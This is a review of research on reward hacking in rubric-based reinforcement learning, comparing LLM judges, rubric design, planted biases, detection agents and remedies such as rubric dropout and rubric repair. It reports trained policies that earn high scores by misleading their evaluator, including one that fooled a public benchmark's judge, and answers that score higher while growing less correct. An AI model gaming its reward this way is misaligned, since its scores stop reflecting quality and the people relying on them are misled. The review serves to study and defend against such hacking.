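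The last two judges in the table agreed with the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, almost equally often, and both reasoned before scoring, but the policies trained on their scores ended up very different. Reasoning alone therefore did not determine how the policy turned out. The main difference between the judges was that the smaller one had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Imitating that reasoning may have given it more of gpt-oss-120b's particular standards, including in situations that the agreement test did not cover.

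Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written at lower effort. Agreement rose with the length of the reasoning, from 79.88 for a judge that wrote about 43 tokens to 85.99 for one that wrote 200 and 89.34 for one that wrote 982. The policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely than those trained with the medium-effort one, and neither group did as well on average as the policies trained with the high-effort judge. Effort had a much larger effect here than Rao and Callison-Burch found when they raised it for judges that already had a rubric. But Liu's judges had no rubric, and their labels came from a model that had reasoned at high effort.

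No judge in the experiment had both a rubric and reasoning, so the results cannot show whether the two work better together. The rubric judge gave one overall score without having to judge each criterion separately. Its rubrics were written by gpt-oss-120b from the instruction and general scoring rules, without a reference answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics written without a reference answer were less effective than those written with one. The finding therefore applies to this kind of rubric, not to the separately checked criteria that Yu and colleagues use.

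The policies trained with reasoning judges did not become better at answering either. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the most successful policy and found that it consistently earned its high scores by misleading the evaluator. Changing the evaluator's instructions did not stop this. The policy also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where it outscored much stronger models at creative writing despite having only 8 billion parameters.

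The reasoning judges had thus reproduced gpt-oss-120b's scores, but those scores no longer measured quality. A judge that learns another model's way of reasoning can also learn its weaknesses, so an answer that gets an undeserved high score from one may get it from both. In this experiment, scoring the answers again with gpt-oss-120b revealed the policies that had exploited the rubric judge, but people had to read the answers to detect the policy that had also exploited gpt-oss-120b.

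## Reward hacking against rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers if the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or if the answers meet every criterion but are worse for a reason the rubric doesn't cover. For example, the message to the friend with diabetes might say "I'll call soon", and the judge might accept this as naming a day. A more careful judge would catch that error. But if the message meets all six criteria and also mentions that the writer has told their whole circle about the diagnosis, even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly has to give full marks, because no criterion covers privacy.

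### Credit for criteria that answers miss

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one pair of runs and gpt-oss-120b in another, with everything else unchanged. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers with the same rubrics. The panel never supplied a reward, so the policies could not learn its weaknesses.

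Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training, medical / science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% / 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
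| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% / 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of the credit the policies gained late in training with GPT-4o-mini as judge was undeserved. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits. HealthBench scores support the panel's verdict. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation with the weaker judge.

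The exploitation that remained with gpt-oss-120b is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. But measured against medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, gpt-oss-120b had a macro F1 of 0.80 and the panel models had 0.79 to 0.81, so the panel was not clearly better than gpt-oss-120b. Some of the panel's rejections may therefore have been mistakes. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 0.76 on medicine and 0.75 on science.

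When the judge gave credit wrongly, it accepted only part of a multi-part criterion (36.0% of cases), credited something the answer implied but never stated (34.6%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29.4%). A judge could catch all three errors by comparing the criterion's wording with the answer, so reasoning should reduce them if the verifiability explanation is right. The better judge was a reasoning model, while GPT-4o-mini has no thinking mode. But the two differ in many other ways, and both had to explain every verdict, so the experiment shows that a better judge helps but not whether reasoning is the cause.

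### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

The second failure occurred even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. In the detailed counts, which exclude ties, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2% of 432 prompts.

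The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics. The trained model's ratings rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on completeness but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 on factual correctness and from 5.71 to 2.80 on conciseness. Its overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 over training.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from these rubrics by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

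This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could go wrong. Under such a rubric, an extra paragraph may satisfy another criterion and loses almost no points even if it contains a mistake. When the policy's answers to a prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false did not change (−0.01), so the answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims.

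These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. The conflict was weaker on HealthBench, where absence criteria make up 22.5% of the rubrics' weight. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 67.8% of prompts, and judges without it preferred the original on 56.7%. HealthBench's prompts were also different, so the balance of its rubrics may not explain the weaker conflict.

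### Whether judges without a rubric are the better standard

The reversal counts as reward hacking only if the verdicts without a rubric are closer to what people want, and no physician compared the two models' answers. The "rubric-free" judges also had something like a rubric, because they had to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. Under their prompt, the correctness rating depended on the number of errors rather than the error rate, and a long answer with several errors had to rank below a shorter accurate one. These priorities are sensible for medical advice, but they count against long answers, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

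*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Qwen3-4B was trained on rubrics in four fields, and two models then served as judges, comparing its answers with those of the untrained model without using a rubric. The table gives the percentage of clear preferences that went to the untrained model.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
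| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the added completeness worth the extra length, while GPT-5.6 Luna did not. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so training on rubrics does not always make answers worse.

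In medicine, the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The consensus criteria cover, among other things, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text. A language model applied these criteria and agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another, so this is not a clinical test. The drop still makes it more likely that the judges without a rubric were right about medicine, but it remains unclear whether they were right about science.

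Judges without a rubric also had an advantage in these comparisons, because no policy had trained against them. They would lose that advantage if developers used them to supply the reward, because policies can learn to mislead them, as happened with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody has a perfect measure of quality to compare it with. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed in which they choose the bias themselves. The policy's reward is

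reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 if it does not. The four features were certain words, a certain tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of instructions and one from HealthBench.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this tendency in answers from the first 60 steps, dividing the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. On HealthBench, tone had a ratio of 1.02 and was exploited from step 68, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.57 and was exploited from step 460. In both datasets, biases with higher ratios were exploited earlier, but each dataset had only three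 exploited biases.

Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 43.2 with the tone bias and 44.4 with the word bias, and it fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias, below the untrained model's score. Scores on Arena-Hard, which tests general requests, often barely changed, so a developer who checked only that benchmark could have missed the problem.

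The testbed makes cause and effect clear but is somewhat unrealistic. A fixed bonus for one feature is simpler and probably larger than most real biases. The "clean" rubric score also comes from a language model with its own biases, and the experiments used one small policy. They tested a judge that rewards the wrong thing, so they provide little evidence about rubrics with missing criteria.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the step where exploitation begins, without seeing the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones. Its best version found all six cases, and its estimates were off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six. The agent can warn a developer about exploitation but does not repair the reward.

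The policy's own probabilities can provide a warning with less computation. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end of the run or nearly so. A developer can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a missing criterion because it is measured against the same rubric.

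### Scoring each step on a random part of the rubric

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one imperfect measure. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard remedy for overfitting. At each training step, the method ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria and scores all answers to the same prompt on the rest. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is ignored.

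The arithmetic shows why this might favour broad improvement. Let a be an answer's weighted lead over its group on one criterion, and f the chance of dropping a criterion. Across random subsets, the answer's total lead has

mean = (1 − f) × sum of a, and variance = f(1 − f) × sum of a².

Suppose one answer leads by 1 point on each of four criteria and another leads by 4 points on a single criterion. With f at 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that leads on several criteria. The paper offers this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

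GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the stronger judge on separate medical and science benchmarks. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results in percent.

| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score at its peak | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
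| Criteria credited only by the training judge, steps 400–600 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, training with the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to the end. Finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, and the stronger judge here cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

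The smaller gains may be due to chance, since nearly every setting was run only once. With the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine, dropout raised the late average from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run reached only 23.1. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, though it also comes from a single run. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and so did giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most.

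Rubrics often state one requirement in several ways, which weakens dropout. If three criteria repeat a requirement and the method has a 50% chance of dropping each one independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the same unstable 4-billion-parameter medical setting, where the other pair of runs showed a loss of 1.1 points.

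### Changing how criteria combine, or which ones exist

Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also kept their wording but combined them differently. It traces much of the problem to the flaw Sadler saw in weighted sums, which is that credit for minor advice can make up for missing the one essential decision. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on the physicians' consensus criteria.

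| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on answer length | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on answering what was asked | 34.2 |
| Groups rewritten with conditions for failure, plus the same extra criterion | 43.1 |

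Missing criteria cannot fully explain the loss, because regrouping the existing criteria recovered about a third of it. The weighted sum cannot fully explain it either, because adding one criterion helped almost as much as regrouping, and every trained model in the table still scored below the untrained one. Shortening the answers by 42% made hardly any difference, which suggests that length was more a symptom than the cause.

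The extra criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some of its benefit is unsurprising. The training judge also applied it unevenly, so it discouraged padding much more than it protected the essential content. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. That rate rose to 81.7% when the researchers added unrequested terms from the rubric to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the sentence with the key advice.

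In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training begins. One model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has a serious flaw. If a separate quality check confirms the flaw, another step revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric only requires the answer to name the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

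Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the method wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so the search for flaws accounts for much of the gain. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the same model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, wrote the flawed answers, confirmed the flaws and revised the rubrics, so any flaw it cannot detect will remain after every round. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises criteria during training, in response to errors in the policy's own answers.

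### Reasoning within the rubric and beyond it

Better reasoning can correct a judge that accepts "I'll call soon" as a day, because the criterion specifies what to look for. But if the judge may return only six verdicts, better reasoning cannot lower the score of the message that reveals the diagnosis. Even if the judge notices the breach of privacy, none of the verdicts can record it. The verifiability explanation therefore covers only part of what a rubric would need to do in training. It explains when reasoning will make the verdicts more accurate, but not whether those verdicts together identify a good answer.

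A broad criterion such as "contains no false medical statements" lets the judge penalize faults that the rubric doesn't list individually. Such a criterion is hard to check because the judge has to find and test every claim. Reasoning should help if the judge knows enough medicine, although factual accuracy was among the attributes on which Cao and colleagues' judges agreed least. Criteria of this kind carried only 3.6% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, so even perfect verdicts on them would have changed the reward very little.

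Asking for an overall rating gives the judge more freedom, and it recovered part of the loss on the physicians' criteria. But a judge with that freedom can also apply preferences that nobody chose, as the opposite verdicts on the science answers show. *RubricArmor* separates finding new criteria from applying them. Before training, a model looks beyond the rubric and writes down new criteria, which people can inspect. The training judge then applies only those. This approach still depends on a model recognising what matters, which the rubric writers in RubricBench often failed to do.
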